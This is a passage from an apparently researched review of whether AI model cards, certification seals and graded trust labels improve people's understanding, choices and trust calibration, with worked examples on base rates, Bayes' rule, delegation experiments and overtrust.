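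Some tests have given better results. *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, 2010) tested a "nutrition label" for website privacy policies on 764 people online. People found information more accurately and more quickly with a standard table, or either of two shorter versions of it, than with ordinary policies. This is some of the best evidence that a nutrition-style layout can improve comprehension as well as please readers. The labels covered facts that fit naturally into a table, such as whether a company shares your address with advertisers. A table of a model's error rates might not work as well, because readers have to interpret the right number as well as find it.

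### Terms that mislead readers

Even expert readers can find the right number and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Medical AI tools often come with figures for sensitivity (the share of ill people the tool flags) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy people it flags). A doctor who has just seen an alert wants a third figure, the chance that this patient is ill.

*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) reports on 160 gynaecologists who were asked to interpret figures of the kind that appear on a model card, though these described breast cancer screening rather than AI. The doctors learned that 1% of the women had cancer, that the test detected 90% of cancers, and that it wrongly flagged 9% of healthy women. They then chose from four answers to how likely it was that a woman with a positive result had cancer.

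The answer is easiest to see by counting people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the test flags nine of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 healthy women. So of the about 98 women who test positive, nine have cancer, or about one in ten. Only 21% of the gynaecologists chose this answer. Most thought the chance was 81% or 90%. After a training session on restating the percentages as numbers of people, 87% got it right.

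The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (share ill × sensitivity) / (share ill × sensitivity + share healthy × false positive rate)

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how common the illness is where the tool is used. Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 9% on two wards. On a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, about 9% of its alerts are right. On a ward where 20% have it, the tool correctly flags 180 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags 72, so about 71% of its alerts are right. Both wards could receive the same accurate model card, but a nurse on the first ward who thought "90%" meant that nine in ten alerts were right would be badly mistaken.

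A better label would give the answer in the form that helped the gynaecologists, such as "on a ward where 1 in 100 patients has sepsis, about 9 in every 100 alerts are right". The vendor cannot fill in the first number for every hospital, so somebody at the hospital has to. This is another reason for a committee to read the card before a nurse sees the alert.

Readers can misunderstand ordinary words too. For *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users about the privacy labels in Apple's app store. The users misunderstood parts of the labels, and unfamiliar terms and a confusing structure put them off. Readers who take "shared" in its everyday sense will similarly misread Twilio's "No" beside the field on sharing customer data, however tidy the layout.

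Grades replace such terms with a letter or a row of stars, but readers then have to know what the grade measures. Someone who sees the AI Energy Score's five stars beside a model's name could easily think the model gives good answers, when the stars rate only its energy use. A simple test would be to show people the stars for two models and ask which model makes fewer mistakes, which can't be determined from the stars.

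### Short labels, long labels and layers

People are more likely to read a short label, but it is less likely to contain what a particular reader needs. Fischer and colleagues found that their interviewees wanted both simplicity and detail, and suggested labels that readers could adjust to their own needs. Several people in the Hugging Face study similarly proposed keeping a basic card for everyone and adding the interactive material for advanced readers. A layered label opens with a few essential facts and leads to the full document for anyone who wants more.

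Layered formats have done poorly in at least one careful test. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, asked 749 internet users factual questions about the privacy policies of six companies. Participants saw either the ordinary policy, a layered version with a short standard summary in front of the full text, or a brief standardised report in bullet points.

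People given the layered version answered faster but less accurately than people given the ordinary policy, probably because many of them stopped at the summary even when the answer was in the full text. People given the bullet-point report did better than those given the ordinary policy on the harder questions. No format enabled people to understand the companies' practices reliably, and policies that scored better on standard measures of readability did not produce better answers. People disliked all the formats about equally, so their ratings alone would not have shown these differences in understanding.

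A layered AI label could fail in the same way. Suppose the first layer gives the model's overall accuracy of 94%, the second gives the 76% for group B, and one reader in ten opens the second layer. Of 100 clinics with many patients from group B, 90 would not see the figure that should worry them most. They might also be more confident than with no summary, because the label would seem to cover the essentials.

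What goes on the first layer therefore matters more than the number of layers. A sensible rule is to include any fact that would change a typical reader's decision, even if it makes the page less tidy. For this model, that means the result for the worst-served group and the uses the developer advises against. The software used to train the model can go on the second layer. Designers can test the first layer by giving it to people on its own and asking them which of several patients the tool is unsuitable for. If they choose wrongly, the fact they were missing needs to move to the first layer.

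Different readers may need different first layers. Under HTI-1, the nurse who received a sepsis alert and the committee that had approved it could open the same 31 attributes. The committee needed most of them, but the nurse could have managed with a single line beside the alert, such as a warning that the tool performs badly in patients who have just had surgery, if that were true. The nurse could see that line without clicking or stopping work, and the full card would still be available to the eight people whose job is to read it.

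## Whether people make better choices with a label

A nurse can understand the warning beside a sepsis alert and still make the wrong decision about the patient. To find out whether labels improve decisions, researchers have to compare people with and without a label on a task where the researchers know the right choice. Few studies of AI labels do this. Erlei and colleagues ran the most informative one, an experiment that turned the lemons argument about hidden quality into a game with real prizes.

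### Ten systems to choose from

Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a photograph of skin showed signs of cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned them 30 coins, worth about ten pence, whether it came from them or the AI. They learned immediately whether the answer was right. Ten new systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it.

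The ten systems were simulated, and three, six or nine of them were bad, depending on the group. The number stayed the same for all 30 decisions, but participants had to work it out for themselves. The game's design assumed that a good system would be right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Earlier studies of the same tasks suggested that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

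Three groups of 50 people, each given a different number of bad systems, saw only the systems' names. Another three groups of 50 could also move the cursor over a system to see an accuracy label, which gave its score on a standard test. Every good system scored about 90%. Two-thirds of the bad systems scored about 65%, but the other third scored as high as the good ones despite doing badly on new cases. Participants knew that a third of the bad systems would have high scores.

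A final group of 30 people also saw a second field, which rated the quality of the system's training data. Together, the two fields were enough to identify every good system with certainty. Erlei and colleagues tested this fuller label only in the market with nine bad systems.

### What the accuracy label was worth

The value of the label is easiest to calculate when six of the ten systems are bad. Without a label, a participant who delegates has a 40% chance of picking a good system. A good system earns 27 coins per decision on average (90% of 30) and a bad one earns 4.5 (15% of 30), so delegating earns:

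0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins

Someone who is right 55% of the time earns 16.5 coins by deciding alone. Delegating therefore loses 3 coins per decision on average.

With the label, participants can rule out the four systems with low scores. That leaves six with high scores, of which four are good and two are bad. Bayes' rule, the formula that also gives the share of sepsis alerts that are right, leads to the same answer:

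chance that a high-scoring system is good = (share good × chance that a good system scores high) / (share good × chance that a good system scores high + share bad × chance that a bad system scores high)

= (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 67%

Delegating to a high-scoring system now earns 19.5 coins on average, 3 more than deciding alone, even though one in three high-scoring systems is bad. Without the label, delegating would earn an average of 3 coins less than deciding alone.

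The label should change an average participant's decision about whether to use AI only in the middle market. With three bad systems, the label raises the chance of picking a good one from 70% to 87.5%, but delegating is worthwhile even without it. With nine bad systems, the label raises the chance from 10% to only 25%, and most people should still decide for themselves.

### What people did with it

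| Bad systems out of ten | Delegated decisions that went to a bad system, without a label | The same, with the accuracy label | Bad systems among those with high scores | Extra coins per ten decisions with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 36 |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 24 |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% | 8 (possibly chance) |

People without a label did about as well as random choice would have. People with the label mostly avoided low-scoring systems. In the middle market, 34.6% of their delegated decisions went to a bad system, almost exactly the rate expected from choosing at random among the six high-scoring systems, two of which were bad. Erlei and colleagues consider this about 15 percentage points too high, but they seem to be comparing it with two bad systems in ten, when the right comparison is two in six. Participants probably used the label about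 as well as anyone could have. When there were three bad systems, they did better than the label alone can explain.

Labels added about 1.2 correct answers in every ten when three systems were bad and about 0.8 when six were. When nine were bad, labels made little difference to earnings. Erlei and colleagues say that labels were enough to offset a doubling of bad systems from three to six, but their analysis of earnings suggests that labels made up nearly two-thirds of the loss. Without labels, the doubling reduced earnings by about 39 coins per ten decisions. Participants with labels and six bad systems earned about 14 coins less than those with no labels and three bad systems.

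The label evidently helped people decide which system to use, but not whether to use one. With and without it, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were bad and 33% when nine were bad. They were right to delegate less as the number of bad systems rose, but they adjusted far too little. When six were bad, an average participant should never have delegated without the label and always have delegated with it.

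Even with complete information, people delegated too little. The 30 people with the fuller label could always find the one good system, which was far more accurate than they were, and they nearly always chose it when they delegated. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins each, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected from always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI despite the label, but they did not test these explanations. Seeing nine out of ten systems marked as poor may also have made AI in general look unreliable. If so, people with the fuller label might have delegated more if only three systems had been bad.

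Experience was a poor substitute for a label. Participants received clear feedback after every decision, but their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved. They guessed too high when three were bad and too low when six or nine were. Buyers of real AI systems usually get slower and less clear feedback, so they would probably learn even less.

### From a simulated market to a real one

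The experiment is good evidence that people can use a simple, truthful label to avoid bad AI systems, because similar groups played the same game with and without labels, every question had a right answer, and participants earned more by choosing well. It is much weaker evidence about the labels AI companies publish.

The benefit depends on how many bad systems can earn a high score. In the middle market, two of the six could. If four could, a high-scoring system would have only a 50% chance of being good, and delegating to it would earn 15.75 coins, slightly less than deciding alone, even though the label would look the same to buyers. Participants in the game knew exactly how often a high score was misleading, but buyers of real systems don't, and suppliers have a reason to make misleading scores more common.

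Erlei and colleagues also made sure that participants understood the labels. A tutorial explained what accuracy and data quality meant, and only people who then answered every question about it correctly could play. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main difficulties with real labels, which is understanding them. The patients who couldn't work out the carbohydrate in a bottle of soda had this difficulty. The experiment also leaves out the difficulty of finding a label, because participants only had to move the cursor to see one.

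The bad systems in the game were unrealistically bad. They were designed to be right only 15% of the time, though random guessing would be right half the time because each question had two possible answers. This makes avoiding bad systems more valuable. For someone who always delegates, the label adds 6 coins per decision in the middle market, but it would add only about 3 if bad systems guessed at random.

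Prices were fixed, checking a label cost nothing, and the simulated suppliers couldn't improve their products, leave the market or cheat on the test. The experiment therefore can't show whether labels lead companies to make better systems, which is a large part of the economic case for labels. Participants also had to accept the AI's answer once they had delegated, whereas a doctor can usually look at a system's answer and reject it.

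Erlei and colleagues conclude that simple disclosure rules that governments can enforce may work better than complex, detailed reporting. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't really test it, because both of its labels were very short. In the only market where people tried both, the label showing accuracy alone added 8 coins per ten decisions compared with no label, while the one showing accuracy and data quality added 91. A second field is worth including if it exposes bad systems that the first one misses.

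### Better arguments for a decision

Other studies have looked at how well people argue for a choice, which is easier to measure than the quality of the choice when nobody knows the right answer. In the email experiment by Bogucka and colleagues, 235 people wrote to recommend or oppose two imaginary supermarket systems. One recognised customers' faces at the checkout to let them pay without a card, and the other read number plates in the car park. Each participant used the one-page impact assessment card for one system and a full report, which covered the same content at greater length, for the other.

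Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. They gave a 1 to vague emails that could have been about any AI system, and a 5 to specific emails that made a clear recommendation and gave varied arguments about matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards.

| Group | Time with report | Time with card | Email score with report | Email score with card |
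|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers (65) | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Compliance experts (65) | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| Members of the public (105) | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 1.91 | 2.92 |

These are large improvements. Members of the public using the card wrote better emails on average, and in less time, than compliance experts using the report. A committee reading these emails would probably prefer the ones based on the card.

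However, participants were free to support or oppose each system, so two people with opposite conclusions about the face-recognition checkout could both score 5. The scoring may also have favoured the card because it listed the benefits, and the risks with their safeguards, in a compact layout that was easy to use in an email. That helps people write the email, but it doesn't mean they weighed the risks any better.

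Some participants worried that the card was too simple, including one developer who suspected that something might be missing from the "big picture". The study can't show whether they were right, because neither system had a hidden flaw that made approving it a mistake. If one had, the researchers could have counted how many people in each group noticed the flaw and opposed the system. The card group's result would have depended largely on whether the person who shortened the report had included the flaw.

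Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between real AI models for two media jobs, describing photographs for web pages and subtitling broadcasts. Participants first chose between two models based on brief descriptions. They then read about a real incident in which AI had gone wrong in a similar job, along with a report on each model's risks, and could change their choice.

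The report for one job was the risk section of the model's original card, and the report for the other was a more detailed one generated by software the researchers had built. The software collected risks from the cards of similar models and from a database of AI incidents, then ranked them, linked them to particular uses and suggested remedies.

Most people changed their choice after reading either kind of report. Among developers, 82% switched after the richer report and 76% after the original card. Among designers, 70% and 62% did. Reading about an incident may explain much of the switching, since everyone read about one at the same stage and no group read about an incident without a report.

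Nobody can tell whether the switches were improvements, because Rao and colleagues deliberately paired models with comparable strengths and risks so that neither was the right answer. They were more interested in how people reasoned. Developers and designers wrote better explanations of their choices after seeing the richer report. The media professionals' explanations also scored higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

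Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading about the risks. This was probably healthy because the two models were about equally good, but it would have been harmful if the report had made people doubt a model that was clearly better.

### How wording and charts change the choice

How a label presents a trade-off can affect which system people choose, even when the figures stay the same. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments on this with more than 1,500 people. Participants saw what two imaginary investment models had earned for men and women, then chose between them. One model had treated both genders equally, while the other had earned more on average but had favoured one gender.

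In one pair, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, while the biased model returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. The better choice depends on who the investor is and what they value. A man who wants the most money would do better with the fair model, and a woman with the biased one. Someone investing for a client of unknown gender can expect more from the biased model, but may think using it is wrong. The clinic choosing between a model that is 94% accurate overall and one that is 90% accurate for both groups faces a similar trade-off.

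In the first experiment, 1,326 people each made 48 such choices. Those who read the returns as text chose the fair model 49.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for those who saw the same returns as bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that people can easily subtract one written number from another and notice the gap, while a chart draws their attention to the tallest bar.

Self-interest also strongly affected people's choices. Among those investing for themselves, 26.1% of women and 17.3% of men chose the fair model when the biased one favoured their own gender, compared with 68.5% of women and 49.6% of men when it was biased against them. A label that reports results by group may therefore affect readers differently depending on their group.

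The advantage of text disappeared in the second experiment, which tested eight wordings and four chart designs on 410 people. Slightly more people chose the fair model with charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%). Gaba and colleagues argue that the two results are not comparable, because the second experiment tested only two levels of bias while the first tested many. That may be right, but designers should not assume that replacing a chart with text will make buyers care more about fairness. The size of the bias had a much larger effect. About 26% of people chose the fair model when the biased model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, and about 58% did when it returned 35% and 85%.

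The third experiment added a written warning to the bar charts: "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". Without a warning, people chose the fair model 38.0% of the time. With the warning above the biased model, that figure rose to 54.2%. When the researchers put the warning above the fair model, where it was false, it fell to 25.4%. Anyone who compared the bars could have seen that the warning was wrong, but many people seem to have believed it over the chart.

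This result supports putting important warnings on the first layer of a label, where they can clearly change what people do. It is also a reason to be careful about who writes them, because a false warning made people less likely to choose the model that someone concerned about unfairness would want. A false reassurance might be just as effective at leading people to choose an unfair model, although Gaba and colleagues did not test one.

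The choices in all three experiments were hypothetical. Participants received the same pay whichever model they picked, so they gave up nothing by choosing the fair one. If their own savings had depended on the choice, they might have tolerated more bias.

### What extra downloads mean

People make real choices between AI models every day on Hugging Face. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment there as part of *What's documented in AI?*, a survey of 32,111 model cards. They took 42 fairly popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words, and gave each a detailed new card. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

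Liang and colleagues then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. They did the same for 92 similar models that did not get new cards, because downloads across the whole site can rise or fall for unrelated reasons. The estimated effect of the cards is:

effect = change in downloads for models with new cards − change in downloads for models without them

The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise for models without new cards. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 48%, while the comparison models showed no clear change.

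The difference between the two batches may just be chance, because there were so few models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden the effect in the first batch, since fewer people download models during a holiday. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both batches, and the holiday would have affected downloads of the comparison models too. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies.

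Even a reliable rise in downloads would not mean that people were choosing better. Imagine a model with 1,000 downloads a week, 600 by people whose task it suits and 400 by people whose task it doesn't. An accurate new card might attract 60 more people from the first group and deter 200 from the second. Downloads would fall to 860, but the share of suitable users would rise from 60% to 77%. A card that only made the model look more professional might raise both groups by 29%. Downloads would rise to 1,290, but the share of suitable users would stay at 60%.

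Downloads are a poor measure of use. Some people download a model, try it briefly and delete it, while one company's software may download the same model many times. To measure whether people chose well, researchers would need to know what each user wanted the model for and how well it worked compared with the alternatives. They could ask a sample of users to describe their tasks, then test each user's chosen model and its closest competitors on that user's task.

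### Other measured decisions

Only one experiment, by Erlei and colleagues, appears to have tested whether labels help people choose between AI systems when the researchers know which choice is right. Erlei and colleagues describe it as the first experimental evidence of its kind and say that very little research exists on how people respond to AI disclosure rules. Many more studies measure trust or intentions, or collect opinions on whether a label would help. For example, the practitioners whom Fischer and colleagues interviewed thought graded labels would help with decisions, but the study did not measure any decisions.

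*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) measured how much people would pay for a privacy label that would perfectly reveal whether future AI systems had data security problems. Its 610 participants first used a simulated shopping site that offered AI personalisation, then bargained with a computerised seller. Afterwards they stated how much they would pay for the label. Their answers had financial consequences, which gave them a reason to be honest.

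The researchers could calculate what the label was worth and compare this with what people offered for it. In the middle market of the lemons game, the accuracy label raises an average participant's earnings from 16.5 to 19.5 coins per decision, so anyone who pays more than 3 coins for it loses money. In the privacy experiment, people's offers were close to the theoretical best amount and on average slightly above it. This suggests that people recognise the value of a trustworthy label, at least when someone guarantees that it is perfect. The offers do not show how well people would choose after reading one.

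*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) measured how accurately people worked with an AI system after someone else had chosen it. Some participants received short descriptions of where the system tended to fail, much like the limitations section of a model card. In one task, the AI confused two types of woodpecker. People who saw only its predictions were significantly worse at telling the birds apart than people working without AI. People who were also told about this weakness avoided the mistake.

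The descriptions made no difference to overall accuracy in a task with satellite images. In another task, accuracy improved mainly because people relied more on the AI in cases the descriptions did not mention, where it was usually right. A list of weaknesses can therefore help by showing people when they can rely on the AI, provided the list is complete. Participants' opinions of the AI did not change significantly, so a survey of their trust would have missed the improvement in accuracy.

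## Whether labels produce trust that the system has not earned

In the woodpecker experiment, people used an AI system more accurately without changing their opinion of it. A label could instead improve people's opinion of a system without helping them notice when it is wrong. Sceptics worry most about seals and grades causing this kind of overtrust. Many studies show that labels can raise trust, but few establish whether the extra trust was deserved.

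### What would show overtrust

To show that a label causes overtrust, researchers need to know what the label conveys, how good the system is, and how much people rely on the system with and without the label. Trust ratings alone are not enough, because a rise in trust is welcome if people had underrated a good system, and some people who say they trust a system still ignore its advice.

Suppose people answer 70% of a set of questions correctly on their own and can leave any question to an AI system. One system is right 90% of the time and another 60%. Both carry the same seal, which makes people rely on them more.

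| | System that is right 90% of the time | System that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Questions left to the system, without the seal | 80% | 40% |
| Questions left to the system, with the seal | 90% | 70% |
| Correct answers, without the seal | 86% | 66% |
| Correct answers, with the seal | 88% | 63% |

The last two rows come from this formula:

correct answers = (share left to the system × the system's accuracy) + (share answered alone × the person's accuracy)

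The seal raises the share of correct answers by 2 percentage points with the good system and lowers it by 3 with the bad one. If people use all sealed systems equally often, the seal helps overall only when more than 60% of those systems are good. Whether extra trust helps therefore depends partly on how carefully certifiers check systems before awarding the seal. Researchers who surveyed only trust might miss this, because they could find that trust rose in both systems and count both increases as successes.

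Erlei and colleagues' lemons game meets all three requirements, and its accuracy label did not make people delegate more often. Most research on seals and grades meets only the first.

### What a seal does to stated trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, reported the first experiment on certification labels for AI. The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed a sample of 302 that matched the Swiss census. Survey participants rated their trust in AI and their willingness to use it on a 100-point scale, before and after seeing a label. They did this for three high-stakes uses (medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval) and three low-stakes ones (music preferences, route planning and price comparison).

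| | Trust without label | Trust with label | Willingness to use without label | Willingness to use with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes uses | 49.4 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low-stakes uses | 66.7 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The increases are moderate, and some of the change may have come from the procedure. Everyone gave ratings before and after seeing a label, and no comparison group rated twice without seeing one. People who see a seal and then answer the same questions again can easily guess what the researchers expect.

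The label was the Digital Trust Label, a real label from a Swiss non-profit foundation. Independent auditors check a service against 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. None of the headings covers how often an AI system is right. Under "reliability", for instance, the provider must take steps to keep the service running. One interviewee noticed this gap and suggested a criterion that the AI had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%.

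A label saying that a service encrypts data gives people good reason to trust it with their medical records, but almost no reason to believe its diagnoses. The survey used a single trust rating, so we can't tell whether the label also made people trust the diagnoses more. It might easily have done so, since one interviewee admitted to often not reading such messages and described the criteria as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah."

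Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in AI systems, but did raise it among people who trusted the issuing institution. Relying on the issuer is reasonable when people can't inspect the standard behind a seal, but it means that a respected institution with a weak standard could do more harm than an unknown one. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, though they also understood these seals least.

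Earlier studies of other products also had mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that gives investment advice, cites some studies in which seals raised trust in online shops and others in which they had no effect. It also describes a proposed "trust tipping point", above which a label adds little because people already trust the product enough. This could explain why the Swiss label had a larger effect for high-stakes uses, where trust started about 17 points lower.

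*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), the largest set of experiments on seals, found stronger effects. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company where an AI system called MyJob decides whom to interview. Some saw that MyJob had earned a label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what the label meant. In the first study, of 128 people, the label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and intention to use such systems by 1.10 points. In the second, of 232 people, it raised both by more than 2 points.

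The second study also tested a fuller label that listed seven European guidelines for trustworthy AI. This label raised trust in MyJob's competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did. The list gave participants useful information about the kinds of requirement behind the seal, but no figure for how often MyJob rejects suitable applicants. De Almeida and colleagues conclude that comprehensive information on a label helps build trust. Their result also suggests that a company could build trust by listing principles without providing test results.

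The third study had 846 participants, chosen to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Some considered MyJob and others MyMusic, which recommends songs. Participants saw that more was at stake with MyJob, but the label raised trust by about the same amount for both, which differs from the Swiss result. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people may assume the certifier has already taken the risks into account. They see an advantage for companies and policymakers, who could use one label for many kinds of AI.

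That assumption is safe only if the certifier holds riskier systems to a stricter standard. If MyJob and MyMusic can both earn the seal by being right 80% of the time, a listener will skip one song in five, while one job applicant in five will get the wrong decision. The same increase in trust would harm applicants much more than listeners.

None of these studies can show that participants trusted a system too much. MyJob does not exist, so nobody can say how much trust it deserves, and the Swiss survey described uses of AI without specifying how well any system performed. Participants also reported only what they would do, and never had to rely on a system's answer.

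### Colours with no rule behind them

In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested labels that had no connection to product quality. A hundred people in Germany and Austria looked at pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products had no label, and others had one like a horizontal traffic light, with red for low trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and green for high. Pfeuffer told participants that the colours reflected how well each product met seven criteria from the European Commission, and briefly described each criterion. The study had no rule for turning the criteria into a colour, and a computer paired colours with products at random.

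Trust in the products, acceptance of them and intention to use them all rose as the label's colour went from red to yellow to green. Participants also said they would pay more for a product with a better colour. Advertising slogans such as "Listens. Thinks things through." had no effect on any of these ratings, so participants were not just agreeing with whatever appeared beside the picture.

The participants had no information about the products except the colours, which a researcher had told them were meaningful, so it was reasonable for them to rely on the colours. The experiment shows that a colour can change how much people trust a product even when nobody has assessed it, provided they believe somebody has. People who rated their own AI skills highly reacted more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. Pfeuffer treats this finding as tentative because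 ratings of red products may have been too low to fall much further.

The ratings of unlabelled products matter more for policy. On average, people rated these products about the same as products with a yellow label. Pfeuffer had found this in an earlier study, but people in that study rated all the unlabelled products first, so they might have chosen the middle of the scale because they had nothing to compare them with. The result was the same in the new study, which showed labelled and unlabelled products in mixed order.

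Unearned trust is a serious problem for voluntary schemes. Suppose 300 products are on sale, of which 100 deserve a green label, 100 yellow and 100 red. Buyers' trust is 4 out of 5 for a green product, 3 for a yellow one and 2 for a red one, and buyers treat an unlabelled product as yellow. Makers of green products gain a point by displaying the label. Makers of yellow products gain nothing and makers of red products would lose a point, so neither group displays it. The 200 unlabelled products get a trust score of 3 but deserve 2.5 on average, and the 100 red ones get a point more than they deserve.

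The problem gets worse if more makers join the scheme. Suppose a large retailer persuades the makers of yellow products to join. Every unlabelled product would then be red, but buyers who kept to their habit would still give it a 3. In the unraveling argument, buyers work out that the last silent seller must be the worst, but these buyers never do. Their unearned trust goes to unlabelled products, so even completely accurate labels on the other 200 would not remove it.

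Pfeuffer concludes that the law should require graded labels on AI products. Sellers would then have to show a red grade instead of leaving the label off. But compulsory labels would also make grading mistakes more harmful. If people trust the colour regardless of the product's quality, they will trust a bad product wrongly labelled green as much as one that earned the label.

A cheaper remedy might be a compulsory notice that a product has no certification. In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, every participant rated a second system after learning that it "has not received a certification label". Those who had just seen a certified system rated the second one's competence at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among those who had not. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. People can evidently hold a lack of certification against a product when they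 are told about it and have just seen a certified one.

However, neither study tested such a notice on its own, and a notice could easily create undeserved distrust. The people who rated the second system lower knew nothing about its quality. A sound product might lack a certificate because the audit fee was too high or the waiting list too long. De Almeida and colleagues warn that the effect on unlabelled systems would be worse if certification were slow or biased.

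### Whether patients are right to defer to a regulator

Patients usually can't test a medical device themselves, so they have to trust somebody. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a label persuade patients. They showed simulated labels to 340 Americans who had recently seen a doctor. The labels described a smartwatch and phone app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots.

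In the first experiment, each participant compared 16 pairs of labels. For each pair, they chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight ways. The table gives the percentage-point change in the chance that people would choose a device.

| Change to the label | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Adding regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
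| High instead of low performance | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Adding oversight by a doctor | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Adding the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing by opt-in instead of opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Adding an endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | +0.1 (possibly chance) | +0.7 (possibly chance) |

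If a device without regulatory approval had a 40% chance of being trusted more than another device, approval would raise that chance to about 59%. Approval had a slightly larger effect on trust than good performance did, but the margins of error overlap.

Much of this looks like sensible deference. Airline passengers are right to rely on an aviation authority's certification instead of inspecting the engines themselves. Medical regulators can likewise demand test data that patients will never see. Regulatory approval raised trust by 25.1 points among patients with better health literacy and by 13.6 points among those with lower health literacy, so the effect does not look like a mistake made mainly by confused readers.

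The small effect of external validation is more worrying. In the experiment, high performance had about six times as much effect on trust. Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as its training data, while external validation uses data from elsewhere, on which models often do worse. A device that scores 95% in internal validation might be only 85% accurate on patients from other hospitals. A device that scores 92% in external validation would then be the better choice for those patients, but people who weigh performance and validation as in the experiment will tend to choose the first device.

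The comparison is not entirely fair to the patients, though. Some labels left out approval information, while every label described some kind of test or safety check, and only the kind varied. Zhu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may have reassured people in both versions. If some labels had included a statement that nobody had validated the device, validation might have mattered much more.

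In the second experiment, each participant rated four labels one at a time. Most people said the labels were easy to understand, though they may not have known what external validation means. Approval (odds ratio 0.63) and doctor oversight (0.75) also made people less inclined to seek a second opinion. If 60% of patients would otherwise want a second opinion, odds ratios of that size would mean about 49% want one with approval and 53% with oversight.

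Skipping a second opinion is sensible if the first doctor examines each alert. But a busy doctor might accept nearly everything the device reports, and then "overseen by your doctor" would add very little protection while making the patient less cautious. Zhu and colleagues warn that patients' trust in their doctors and hospitals may inflate their expectations of AI and lead them to rely on it too much. Their experiments can't show whether this happens, because the device was imaginary and nobody had to decide whether to act on an alert.

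Zhu and colleagues explain that varying the label on a real device would be unethical because some patients would receive false performance figures. Researchers could detect overtrust without deceiving anyone by giving half the patients an accurate label and the other half the usual leaflet, then recording how often each group acts on correct and false alarms.

### Accuracy on the label and accuracy in use

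A label has the most influence before people have used a system, because afterwards they can compare it with their own experience. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust in it, and that the effect of the stated figure could change with what people observed. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises controlled studies of this kind and reports that observed accuracy often matters more than stated accuracy, although early impressions can persist.

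Overtrust can persist because experience corrects a misleading label only when users find out whether the system was right and see enough cases to judge. Suppose a label gives 94% accuracy for a system that is right only 76% of the time for a particular user. In 15 cases, that user should expect three to four mistakes, compared with about one if the label were right. By luck, about one in eleven such users would still see no more than one mistake and have no reason to doubt the label.

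Ventura and colleagues compared warnings about a model's limits with experience of the model. They recruited 418 British adults to evaluate a real AI system that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or as melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person saw 15 cases with the system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

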